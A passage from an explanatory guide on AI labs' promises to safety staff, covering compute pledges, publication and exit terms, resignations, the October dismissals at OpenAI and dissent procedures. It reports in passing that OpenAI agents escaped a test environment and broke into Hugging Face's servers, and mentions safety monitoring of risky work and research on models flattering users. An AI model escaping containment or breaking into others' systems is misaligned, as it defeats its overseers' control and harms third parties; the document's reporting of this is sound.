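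Kahn's reporting shows that people close to the team believed OpenAI had broken the pledge, and that belief is what mattered for keeping staff. The reporting doesn't prove that OpenAI had broken the pledge as worded by the time of May 2024, because the four years run until July 2027.

Another ambiguity emerged that summer about who would receive the compute. In the Office of Senator Schatz's *Letter to OpenAI* (2024), five US senators asked Altman whether the company would honour its commitment to dedicate 20% of its computing resources to safety research. BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI says dedicated to safety in letter to US lawmakers* (2024) reports that OpenAI said it would do so over multiple years. OpenAI's letter added that the commitment had always covered safety work across the company, not just one team. Altman repeated the point in a post that appears in NDTV's *OpenAI says dedicated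 to safety in letter to US lawmakers*.

The original announcement gives this reading some support, because OpenAI had said it expected many teams to contribute. But the announcement was about controlling AI more capable than people, and "safety efforts" is a far wider category that could include filtering abuse out of current products. If all of that counts, OpenAI could keep the promise without giving the Superalignment team any GPUs. Altman's post, like the senators' question, also left out the words "secured to date", which, taken literally, changes the promise from a fixed amount of compute to a share of a growing total. OpenAI doesn't appear to have released figures that would show whether it has kept any of these versions of the promise.

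### A checklist for compute

OpenAI could have avoided most of these arguments by settling six details in writing. The right-hand column of the table shows a hypothetical promise to a smaller team.

| Detail | OpenAI's pledge of July 2023 | A promise that a team could check |
|---|---|---|
| Quantity | 20% | 400 GPUs of a named type, or 5% of research compute if that is more |
| Denominator | Compute "secured to date", with no total given | All GPU-hours the company uses for research and development that quarter |
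| Dates | "Over the next four years" | Every quarter from January 2027 to December 2028 |
| Who can refuse | No one named | The chief executive only, in writing, for up to two weeks a quarter |
| What follows a failure | Nothing specified | The company repays the hours the next quarter, and after two short quarters any member may leave with six months' pay |
| When it lapses | Presumably July 2027 | December 2028, or six months after the company openly revises the team's mandate |

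The promised quantity combines a fixed number of GPUs with a share because each protects against a different risk. A fixed number matters less as the company grows, as happened with the 5 units. A share keeps up with growth, but it provides less compute if the company cuts its research, and managers can change the amount by reclassifying work. For a team of eight, 400 GPUs running all year come to about 3.5 million GPU-hours, which someone can check against the usage logs in an afternoon.

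The same work can be reported as different shares of compute, depending on what is counted and which total is used. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposes that AI companies regularly disclose how they use their compute and that an independent auditor verify the figures. In one of its example disclosures, research that makes models more capable takes 64% of all compute and other research takes 4%. That 4% is also about 6% of the compute used for research (4 ÷ 68). If the company adds the 4% it uses for classifiers that guard against misuse, it can announce 8%. All three figures would be accurate, so a promise has to specify which one it means. The paper proposes these disclosures in order to slow AI development, but a safety team could use the same records to check whether it got its compute.

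Somebody must have the power to refuse researchers compute, because a company may need every GPU for a week to deal with a security breach. That person shouldn't be a manager whose own projects would get the compute. The limit of two weeks a quarter also matters, because the Superalignment team seems to have lost its compute through ordinary budgeting rather than a single emergency.

A promise is only a statement of intent if breaking it has no consequences. Giving the team extra compute later is fair after a brief shortage, but it is a poor remedy if the team has lost a year. The option to leave with six months' pay gives managers a reason to prevent such a loss. A very harsh penalty would tempt managers to relabel other work as the team's, so someone outside the chain of command should check the logs.

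An employer can reasonably set a condition under which a promise lapses if it states the condition at the start, but staff will see it differently if the condition first appears when the promise starts to bind. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped pledges to pause development on their own if they approached certain danger points. Some now made their pledges depend on what competitors did. The index's reviewers complained of moving goalposts. A company that isn't in a position to act alone could have said so when it made the pledge, and employees would have known what they were relying on.

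Another of OpenAI's promises shows that precise terms can work. In October 2025 it signed an agreement with California's attorney general that gave its nonprofit foundation a year to appoint one more director who did not also sit on the company's board. The foundation appointed Paul Christiano, who has a background in AI safety, about six weeks before the deadline, according to *OpenAI Report Card* (2026), a campaigners' website. The campaigners complained that this was the bare minimum, since nine of the foundation's eleven directors still sat on both boards. Organisations often do exactly what a precise promise requires, so staff should ask for what they need. OpenAI probably kept this promise partly because an attorney general can take a company to court, which a research team usually can't do.

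### Freedom to publish

Promises about publication need the same details, and the denominator is the easiest to overlook. Suppose a company tells candidates that it approves 90% of the papers its researchers submit. If the researchers finish 20 projects, submit only the 10 that look uncontroversial and get 9 approved, the figure is correct, but the public sees only 45% of the projects. A candidate should ask how many finished projects led to a public paper, and talk to someone whose paper didn't appear.

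A useful promise might commit the company to decide on every paper within 30 days and treat silence as approval. It would name one person who can refuse publication and list the permitted grounds, such as security or customers' private data. Embarrassment to the company should not be one of them. If the company misses the deadline or refuses on other grounds, the researcher could publish a summary without the sensitive details. The promise should also say whether researchers can publish finished work after they leave, because otherwise a manager can delay a paper until its author leaves.

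Some safety research is dangerous to publish, such as a detailed method for removing a model's safeguards. An organisation that does mostly this kind of work would do better to promise researchers an internal audience than publication, for instance a presentation to the board or to a government institute. This won't satisfy someone who wants publications to help their career, and both sides are better off finding that out at the interview.

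### Choice of topic

A promise of free time can shrink just as a promise of compute can. A researcher promised 20% of working time for a topic of their choice should get about a day a week. If managers apply the 20% only to the time left after launches, and launches take 60% of the year, the researcher gets 8% of the year. The promise therefore has to refer to contracted hours and set a date by which the researcher can make up lost days.

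This promise is also the one most likely to cause drift. If an organisation recruits three people by letting each choose a topic outside the mandate, it has committed part of its research capacity to other work before they start. It should limit the choice to topics within the mandate, apart from capped outside time like that described earlier.

Even a research topic within the mandate can stop being useful. If an organisation promises a researcher interpretability work with no end date and later finds good evidence against the method, the researcher could object, with some reason, to being moved off it. It is safer to promise the topic for a fixed period, perhaps 18 months, followed by a review. If the mandate changes sooner, the organisation could give the researcher three months to finish or hand over the work, and help them find a post elsewhere.

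### Equity and exit terms

An offer of equity (shares or rights to shares in the company) should state both the number of shares and the fraction of the company they represent. For example, 10,000 shares are 0.01% of a company with 100 million shares, but only 0.008% if it later issues another 25 million. Employees also need to know when the shares vest (when they have earned them), when they can sell them and who can block a sale. A large unvested holding may keep a researcher at the company without keeping them on the mandate, since someone waiting for a vesting date has a reason to accept whatever task a manager assigns.

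OpenAI's former exit terms show what can happen when a promise is set to lapse under an unwelcome condition. Departing employees had to sign an agreement not to criticise the company or acknowledge that the clause existed. If they broke the agreement, its terms allowed OpenAI to take back their vested equity. OpenAI also told staff that they would forfeit their equity if they refused to sign, Kahn reported. After the news site Vox revealed the terms in May 2024, Altman wrote that he had been unaware of the provision and was embarrassed by it. He said that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and was correcting the paperwork. That summer the company told the senators that it would not enforce such agreements unless both sides had agreed not to disparage each other.

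The threat could work even if OpenAI never carried it out. Kahn's sources insisted on anonymity because they feared for their jobs, their vested equity or both. Former staff are often best placed to say whether a team received its compute or could publish its papers, so an exit clause that silences them makes the employer's other promises harder to check. A candidate should ask to see the exit agreement before accepting an offer. If the employer won't show it, the candidate should value the equity as if the company could take it back.

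### Newer compute commitments

No AI company appears to have made a comparable public pledge to a particular safety team since 2023, despite the departures and reorganisations that followed. The newer figures are measurements, running costs or proposals, though readers can easily mistake them for pledges.

Anthropic estimated that safety work used about 6% of its research and development compute between 13 and 20 July 2026 (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July*, 2026). *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, the Anthropic paper that gives the estimate, proposes compute allocation as one of three measures for the public to track. The company plans to let outside evaluators monitor such figures. The estimate covers only eight days, which may not be typical of a year, and Anthropic has not promised any team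 a 6% share. A series of these figures would still help a candidate see whether the share had been falling before anyone offered a guarantee.

In August 2026 OpenAI said that a new system for monitoring its riskiest work adds about 20% to the compute used by the work it covers (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*). This figure has no stated connection with the 20% pledged in 2023. The extra compute is used to run other projects more safely and does not give safety researchers more for their own experiments. But if the 2023 pledge covers safety efforts of every kind, OpenAI could perhaps count the monitoring towards it, which is a good reason for a team to be named in the promise.

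*We need commitments for 25% compute for safety by 205 ECI points*, a LessWrong post by ptd (2026), proposes tying a pledge to model capability instead of a calendar date. Companies would commit 25% of their compute to safety by the time their models score 205 on a capability index kept by Epoch AI, where OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scores 169. This is sensible if nobody can predict when the more dangerous models will arrive. The 25% figure has a weaker basis, since the post takes it from the share of a nuclear plant's capital costs that goes on safety. For an individual team, a trigger like this would work best alongside a guaranteed minimum of compute that starts at once, because researchers need to run experiments before the pledge takes effect, which may be three years away.

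### When to promise nothing

An employer should sometimes decline to promise anything, particularly when the person speaking doesn't control the resource. A team leader whose compute depends on a quarterly meeting can tell a candidate what the team received in each of the last four quarters and what it has asked for next, so the candidate can judge the risk. If the leader says "you'll have the compute you need", the candidate will remember a promise that the people at the quarterly meeting know nothing about.

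Whether a promise helps to keep someone depends on how likely the employer is to honour it. In an invented example, a researcher has a 60% chance of staying for two years if the employer promises nothing, 80% if it makes a promise and keeps it, and 30% if it breaks one. If k is the chance of keeping the promise, then making it is worthwhile when:

0.8 × k + 0.3 × (1 − k) > 0.6

This works out as k > 0.6. If a manager is only half sure of delivering, making the promise would lower the chance that the researcher stays from 60% to 55%. If the manager makes the same promise to a whole team and breaks it, the losses also come together, because everyone learns of the breach in the same week. Eight researchers are harder to replace than one, and a team of eight may do all of the organisation's interpretability research.

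It can also be unwise to promise a share of compute to an agenda that may be obsolete in a year, though tying up the compute may do less harm than managers fear. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models an AI company that divides its compute between making models more capable, safety research and serving customers. When Gan compared rules that give safety a constant share, the company lost little by committing to one before anyone knew how well the safety research would work, unless that research also made the models more capable. This exception is substantial, because methods that make an AI model follow instructions better often make it more useful too. Gan's model also doesn't cover staff retention, and its result applies to safety research as a whole. A company could therefore reasonably promise a share to safety for several years and to a particular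 method for only one.

Even when an employer makes no explicit promises, new staff form beliefs about what it owes them from the website, the interview and what colleagues got. An employer that can't guarantee something should therefore say so before the candidate accepts. For an interpretability job, the offer letter might state that the team currently spends about 70% of its time on interpretability, that launches could reduce this, and that the company doesn't guarantee that share or any compute. Some good candidates will turn the job down, but they might well have left within a year of discovering these limits on the job.

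## Handling disagreement over the mission: resignations, dismissals and closed teams

People who believe in an organisation's mission will often work there for less money than they could earn elsewhere. They are also likely to object or leave if they think the organisation has stopped doing the work they joined to do.

Stuart Bunderson and Jeffery Thompson, who had earlier proposed the idea of ideological currency, interviewed zookeepers for *The Call of the Wild* (2009) and then surveyed 982 of them at 157 zoos in the United States and Canada. Keepers who felt called to the work found more meaning in it and were more willing to give up pay, free time and comfort. They also saw the work as a moral duty and held their zoo to a higher standard. The survey was done only once, so it can't show that the calling made keepers more demanding.

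AI safety researchers who hold their employer to a high standard have much less to judge it by than zookeepers, who can at least see whether the animals are well. Nobody can directly observe whether a company is making a future disaster less likely, so two equally committed colleagues can reach opposite conclusions about the same employer.

### Leaving or objecting

*Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), by the economist Albert Hirschman, describes how people respond when an organisation gets worse. They can leave (exit) or stay and complain (voice). A complaint carries more weight if managers believe the person might otherwise leave. But the people who care most about quality often leave first, and the organisation loses their complaints. Hirschman's example was the Nigerian railway, which stayed bad despite competition from lorries because the customers most likely to demand better had switched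 to them. Loyalty delays departure, which gives complaints time to work.

Hirschman also noticed that leaving achieves less when the organisation's output affects everyone. Parents who move their children to a private school still live among people who went to the public school. Similarly, a researcher who resigns from an AI company still lives with whatever it builds, which is a reason to stay and try to influence it. That reasoning can keep someone in a job indefinitely, because staying seems more important as the work looks more dangerous.

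### Two resignations from Anthropic

Mrinank Sharma had led Anthropic's Safeguards Research team since it was formed in early 2025, according to Landymore's *Anthropic Researcher Quits in Cryptic Public Letter*. His work there included defences against bioterrorism and research on why models flatter their users. In February 2026 he posted a resignation letter warning that "the world is in peril". Entrepreneur's *AI Researchers Are Quitting OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026) reports that he gave no specific reason for leaving, but wrote that he had repeatedly seen how hard it was "to truly let our values govern our actions". Elliott reported for the British radio station LBC that Sharma planned to take a degree in poetry.

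The letter could be a complaint about Anthropic, about people in general or about Sharma himself. A funder can't infer from it that his team had moved away from its mandate, and would learn more by asking what the team worked on before and after he left.

Jacob Coxon was much more explicit when he resigned that September. After three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic, he wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and that he was leaving the industry. According to Stanciuc's (2026) summary in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, Coxon argued that the companies' safety work is real but inadequate to the pressure they are under, and that researchers see the danger but carry on because they expect a competitor to go faster if they stop.

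According to Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, Coxon left Anthropic after four months, two months before any of his shares there would have vested. He still held equity in OpenAI. He probably meant what he wrote, since he gave up money by leaving, but that doesn't show he was right. He also told Mills that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to keep up with competitors, but worried that it would. He worked on pretraining, so his departure provides little evidence about whether Anthropic's safety teams do the research they were set up to do. He objected to the company's whole approach of building the most capable models and trying to make them safe.

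Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied the next day that Coxon was correct about the danger. He put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10%. He said his personal view was that Anthropic was trying its best but did "not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence". Hubinger stayed, so people who remain at a company don't necessarily think the risk is small.

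### OpenAI's dismissals in October

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that some of its AI agents had escaped from a test environment and broken into the servers of Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. OpenAI brought in METR to investigate. In early October it dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak had been METR's technical contact, and Balesni had also worked on the investigation.

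OpenAI said it had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information" and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (Chan, 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*). The company reportedly checked the researchers' personal phones and found disappearing messages switched on in their Signal chats with Ryan Greenblatt, then at Redwood Research (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*). The three say they never gave OpenAI's confidential information to anyone outside the company.

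They set out their side in an open letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies, Korbak, Wang and Balesni, in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, with a separate explanation for each person:

- Korbak had to work closely with METR on an investigation without precedent, while OpenAI was still writing the policies for it.
- Balesni was negotiating with other companies over commitments to keep models monitorable, meaning that people can follow a model's written reasoning. He says he kept his managers informed, discussed the work with board members and removed sensitive details before sharing anything.
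- Wang had permission to read an executive's email for recruiting. She says she asked IT to end this access, which it failed to do, and that she reported it within minutes when she opened a sensitive message by accident.

The letter is a first-hand account, but its writers have an obvious stake in the dispute. Most of its complaints are about unclear rules and frightened colleagues. Balesni went further on X, writing that he believed the company had fired them for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests.

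Both sides could be partly right, since the researchers may have broken a rule that was vague or new. To find out, an investigator would need the dated text of the policy, the messages, and a list of other employees who had done similar things without punishment. 爱范儿's *OpenAI元老的一封离职信，揭开了奥特曼最不想承认的真相* (2026), a Chinese report, includes a post by Joshua Achiam, who had left OpenAI in July. Achiam did not think safety researchers should be free to disclose any technical secret, but said the kind of information they had supposedly mishandled mattered a great deal. In late October, twenty Democrats in the House of Representatives asked OpenAI what the three had shared and with whom.

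The researchers' first request was that OpenAI keep its promise to embed outside safety auditors, since they feared that it would use the dismissals as an excuse to back out. OpenAI did not back out, and in mid-November it announced agreements with four embedded assessors, including METR and Apollo, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. OpenAI can redact confidential information from the assessors' reports and ask them to delay publication.

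### Robinson's essay

David Robinson resigned from OpenAI around the same time, after three and a half years. He had overseen the safety reports for 12 launches, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). In an essay in The Atlantic, he wrote that OpenAI "has thrived by trial and error" and that this no longer worked for more capable AI. He described his colleagues as clever and well-meaning, but said the company went from one launch to the next without enough care. *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he wanted AI companies to copy nuclear plants by planning slowly and building in layers of backup. OpenAI replied that it was tightening security, working more with outside testers and making sure its models did not become more capable than it could safely manage.

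Having worked on 12 launches, Robinson is a good witness to what they are like. The House Democrats' letter also gives Robinson's account some support. Citing The New York Times, it says that two employees warned executives months before the Hugging Face breach that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives reportedly answered that the tests had to move fast so that the models could ship on time. If this is accurate, the employees raised their concerns internally, as Hirschman would have advised, and it made no difference.

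### Has a closed team's mandate gone, or spread?

In February 2026 OpenAI closed its Mission Alignment team, which it had created in 2024 to promote its mission of making advanced AI benefit everyone. Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* reported that the company moved the seven staff to other teams and made their leader, Achiam, chief futurist. Platformer's columnist discloses that his boyfriend works at Anthropic. OpenAI told TechCrunch that this was a routine reorganisation and that the staff were doing similar work in their new jobs.

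In July OpenAI put its safety and research teams under Mia Glaese, vice president of research and safety. Johannes Heidecke, who had been head of safety systems since 2024, left after the restructuring. According to *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* (Stan, 2026), it was the second time in under two years that OpenAI had placed its safety organisation under a research leader.

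A company that merges its safety team into the rest of the organisation may have dropped the mandate and be using the merger to avoid saying so. Or it may have spread the mandate across its teams, so that the people who build models also make them safe. The second explanation is plausible, since a separate team can find a problem that nobody in product development has time to fix.

Suppose a team of 12 spends 90% of its time on safety research, the equivalent of 10.8 full-time posts. The company then moves each member to a different product team, where they can spend 40% of their time on safety research, or 4.8 posts in all. Making up the six lost posts would take 60 engineers, each spending a tenth of their time on safety. These engineers might test their own products very well, but they could not replace six people working full-time on one hard problem for two years.

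An outsider with access to the records could check four things a year after the change.

| What to check | If the mandate has spread | If the company has dropped it |
|---|---|---|
| Staff | As many person-months go to the same research, under whatever team name | Former members do other work and nobody has replaced them |
| Compute | Safety experiments get at least as many GPU-hours as before | Requests now compete with product work and usually lose |
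| Authority over releases | A named person without a launch target can delay a release, and has done so | Safety staff advise, and the person with the launch date decides |
| Published work | Papers or safety reports continue on the same questions | The old questions disappear, or only finished projects come out |

Published work is the most visible sign but the least reliable, because papers already under way can keep appearing for a year after a team has closed. Authority over releases is probably the most informative, because a company can describe anything as safety research but would find it hard to fake having held back a launch.

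OpenAI's Mission Alignment team worked more on explaining the mission than on researching it, so its compute and papers are weak evidence about it. Achiam's departure within about five months suggests that the chief futurist role did not sustain the work for long. In the July merger's favour, the combined organisation could still stop a release. In the autumn OpenAI cancelled the launch of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model had failed its own safety tests. However, OpenAI was under intense scrutiny after the Hugging Face breach, and one cancellation doesn't show what would happen in a quieter year. The executives who reportedly put the launch schedule first did so while safety still had its own head, so a separate team had not guaranteed authority either.

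Outsiders can't always tell whether a team still exists. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks, and split the work among other teams. OpenAI denied having disbanded it, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026). A list of who does the work now would be more useful than an argument about whether the team was disbanded. Anyone with the records could already apply the one-year test to the Superalignment team.

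### What happens to those who stay, and where leavers go

Korbak and colleagues argued that their dismissal had made former colleagues afraid to speak. If conduct that was normal last month can cost someone their job, they wrote, everybody has to guess what is allowed. The three can't know how most colleagues feel, but their reasoning is sound. A vague rule with a severe punishment will deter people from much permitted work, including the conversations with outside evaluators that OpenAI wanted them to have.

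Fear of this kind has come up at OpenAI before. Daniel Kokotajlo, who left in 2024, told Fortune (2024) of a "chilling effect" on staff who tried to publish research on the risks of advanced AI. If researchers respond by choosing less contentious topics, the team's work will move away from its mandate even if nobody resigns.

Departures can also spread. In a 2009 study of a bank and a hospitality company, Will Felps and colleagues found that people were more likely to quit if their co-workers were looking for other jobs. As in the attraction-selection-attrition model, the remaining staff may end up agreeing with management because those who disagreed have left. But a public exit can make it easier for others to speak. Hubinger's remarks about Anthropic having no plan came in response to Coxon's post, which had over 115 million views.

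Staff who leave often join another organisation in the same field. Andrea Vallone, who had led OpenAI's research on how ChatGPT responds to people in mental distress, joined Anthropic, according to TechBriefly (2026). Kokotajlo founded a nonprofit that forecasts AI. Researchers also commonly move to OpenAI from elsewhere in the field. Korbak had previously worked at Anthropic, Wang at Britain's AI Security Institute and Balesni at Apollo. The field keeps researchers who continue the same work at a new employer, although the old employer may lose its only expert. Sharma, who turned to poetry, and Coxon both left the field.

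### The people who leave quietly

Public resignations are a poor sample of staff opinion because people who stay don't post letters saying so. They are also a poor guide to why people leave. In an invented company with 200 safety staff, 40 leave in a year. Five post their reasons, and four of the five blame the company's attitude to safety. Those same posts could appear whether few or many of the other 35 left for that reason. If three of them did, it explains 7 of the 40 departures, or about 18%. If 20 did and kept silent to protect their company shares, it explains 24, or 60%.

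Some readers of Robinson's essay wanted anyone who resigns on grounds of conscience to disclose how much stock they had sold. That would be useful but hard to interpret, because people who are already rich can speak honestly with less financial risk than others, who may have good reason to say nothing.

There are very few turnover figures. In the 2024 Fortune article, Kokotajlo estimated that OpenAI's staff working on the safety of highly advanced AI had fallen from about 30 to about 16, but this is one former employee's count from a year of unusual upheaval. SignalFire, a venture capital firm, estimated in 2025 that 80% of Anthropic's recruits were still there after two years, compared with 67% at OpenAI. Its figures cover all kinds of staff and don't include reasons for leaving. They suggest that even a well-liked AI company loses a fifth of its recruits within two years, so a few departures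 from a large safety team are not surprising.

No AI company seems to publish turnover figures for its safety teams. Half a page a year would be enough to state how many people were in each team in January, how many joined, left or transferred, and how many of the leavers told an independent interviewer that they disagreed with the mission.

### How strict to be about the mission

In November 2026 the Center for AI Safety organised a statement that called Anthropic "not a safe AI company". According to The Next Web's report, *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO*, the charge is that Anthropic warns against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The organisers also cited Anthropic's February decision to drop its commitment to pause unilaterally. They counted over 1,000 signatures within a week.

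Anthropic justifies working at the frontier partly on the grounds that safety research needs the most capable models, which is true of only some research agendas. It also argues that powerful AI is probably coming regardless of what it does, so it is better to have developers who care about safety at the frontier than to leave it to others. Whether this second argument is right depends on what other companies would have done if Anthropic had never existed, which nobody can observe.

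Anthropic announced the February change and gave reasons for it, so it was a revision, but the signatories dispute whether it was sound. The argument that a competitor would do it anyway has a particular weakness here, because it can justify continuing both when the company is behind and must catch up to have influence, and when it is ahead and must stay there. Staff could hold Anthropic to the argument more easily if the company named a result that would count against it, such as evidence that rivals had brought forward their own releases in response to its models.

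The signatories ranged from safety researchers to people who want AI to develop faster. They could agree that Anthropic's conduct didn't match its warnings but disagree about whether it should change the conduct or the warnings. A manager who wants to be strict about a mission has the same difficulty, and has to decide exactly what staff must accept.

Hiring strictly for agreement with the mission protects a mandate, because a launch manager will think twice before asking for a fourth month of launch testing if everyone on the interpretability team would object. But it also shrinks the pool of candidates. If 20 of 100 candidates are good enough and 30 of the 100 share the organisation's exact view of AI risk, only about six will qualify on both counts, assuming the two are unrelated. Staff who joined for one method may also treat any change of method as a betrayal. Google DeepMind's interpretability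 team would have found it very hard to give up on reverse-engineering models if it had hired only people who thought nothing else was worth doing.

It therefore makes sense for an organisation to be strict about its purpose and the promised work, but relaxed about what staff believe. An evaluator who thinks catastrophe is unlikely can still test a model honestly. Someone who would hide a bad result to protect a launch should not have the job, no matter how worried about AI they say they are.

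### Procedures for dissent

Robinson's comparison with nuclear power is useful because nuclear regulators have a formal process for disagreement. An employee of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission can file a "differing professional opinion". A panel that includes someone the employee nominated examines it, a senior manager must decide in writing, and the employee can appeal.

A safety organisation could copy most of this. The objector writes a page on what is wrong, what evidence would change their mind and what they want done. Someone with no stake in the launch replies within, say, ten working days, or two if a release is close. If the objection concerns the mandate, a copy goes to the board or the funder. Under this process, the two employees who reportedly warned OpenAI about monitoring would at least have received a signed and dated reply.

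The organisation also needs a written rule on which outside evaluators staff may contact, what they may share, through which apps and with whose approval. Korbak and colleagues asked OpenAI for something like this. The rule should apply only from the day staff receive it, and a warning is usually enough for a first minor breach. Safety staff shouldn't be free to share whatever they like, because a company has secrets worth protecting, including details that would help someone steal or misuse a model.

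A dissent procedure guarantees only a reply. The US State Department has had a dissent channel since 1971. In 2016, 51 diplomats used it to urge military strikes against the Syrian government, but the policy stayed the same. That may have been the right decision, and an organisation can't act on every objection and still finish its work. But if staff have filed 30 objections in two years and none has changed a decision, they will stop filing them. The organisation should count how many objections it received, how many it answered on time and how many led to a change.

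In a small organisation, such as a nonprofit of 12 people, everyone will know who wrote an anonymous objection, and it may be about the director. A board member or an outside adviser can receive objections instead of the director, provided the director wasn't the only one who chose them.

Staff who disagree with their employer over the mission have limited legal protection. A California act in force since January 2026 requires the largest AI developers to give certain staff an anonymous way to report catastrophic dangers, and protects them if they go to the authorities. It doesn't appear to protect a researcher who reports a concern to an outside nonprofit. It also wouldn't cover a complaint that eight interpretability researchers had spent their year on launch tests, since that isn't a catastrophic danger.

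Some disagreements are too basic for any procedure to resolve. Coxon thought the companies should not be racing at all, so Anthropic could have satisfied him only by stopping. When someone leaves over a disagreement like this, a manager can let them keep their vested shares and explain their reasons in public, as long as they reveal no secrets. The manager can also ask for a month's handover so that others can continue the research.
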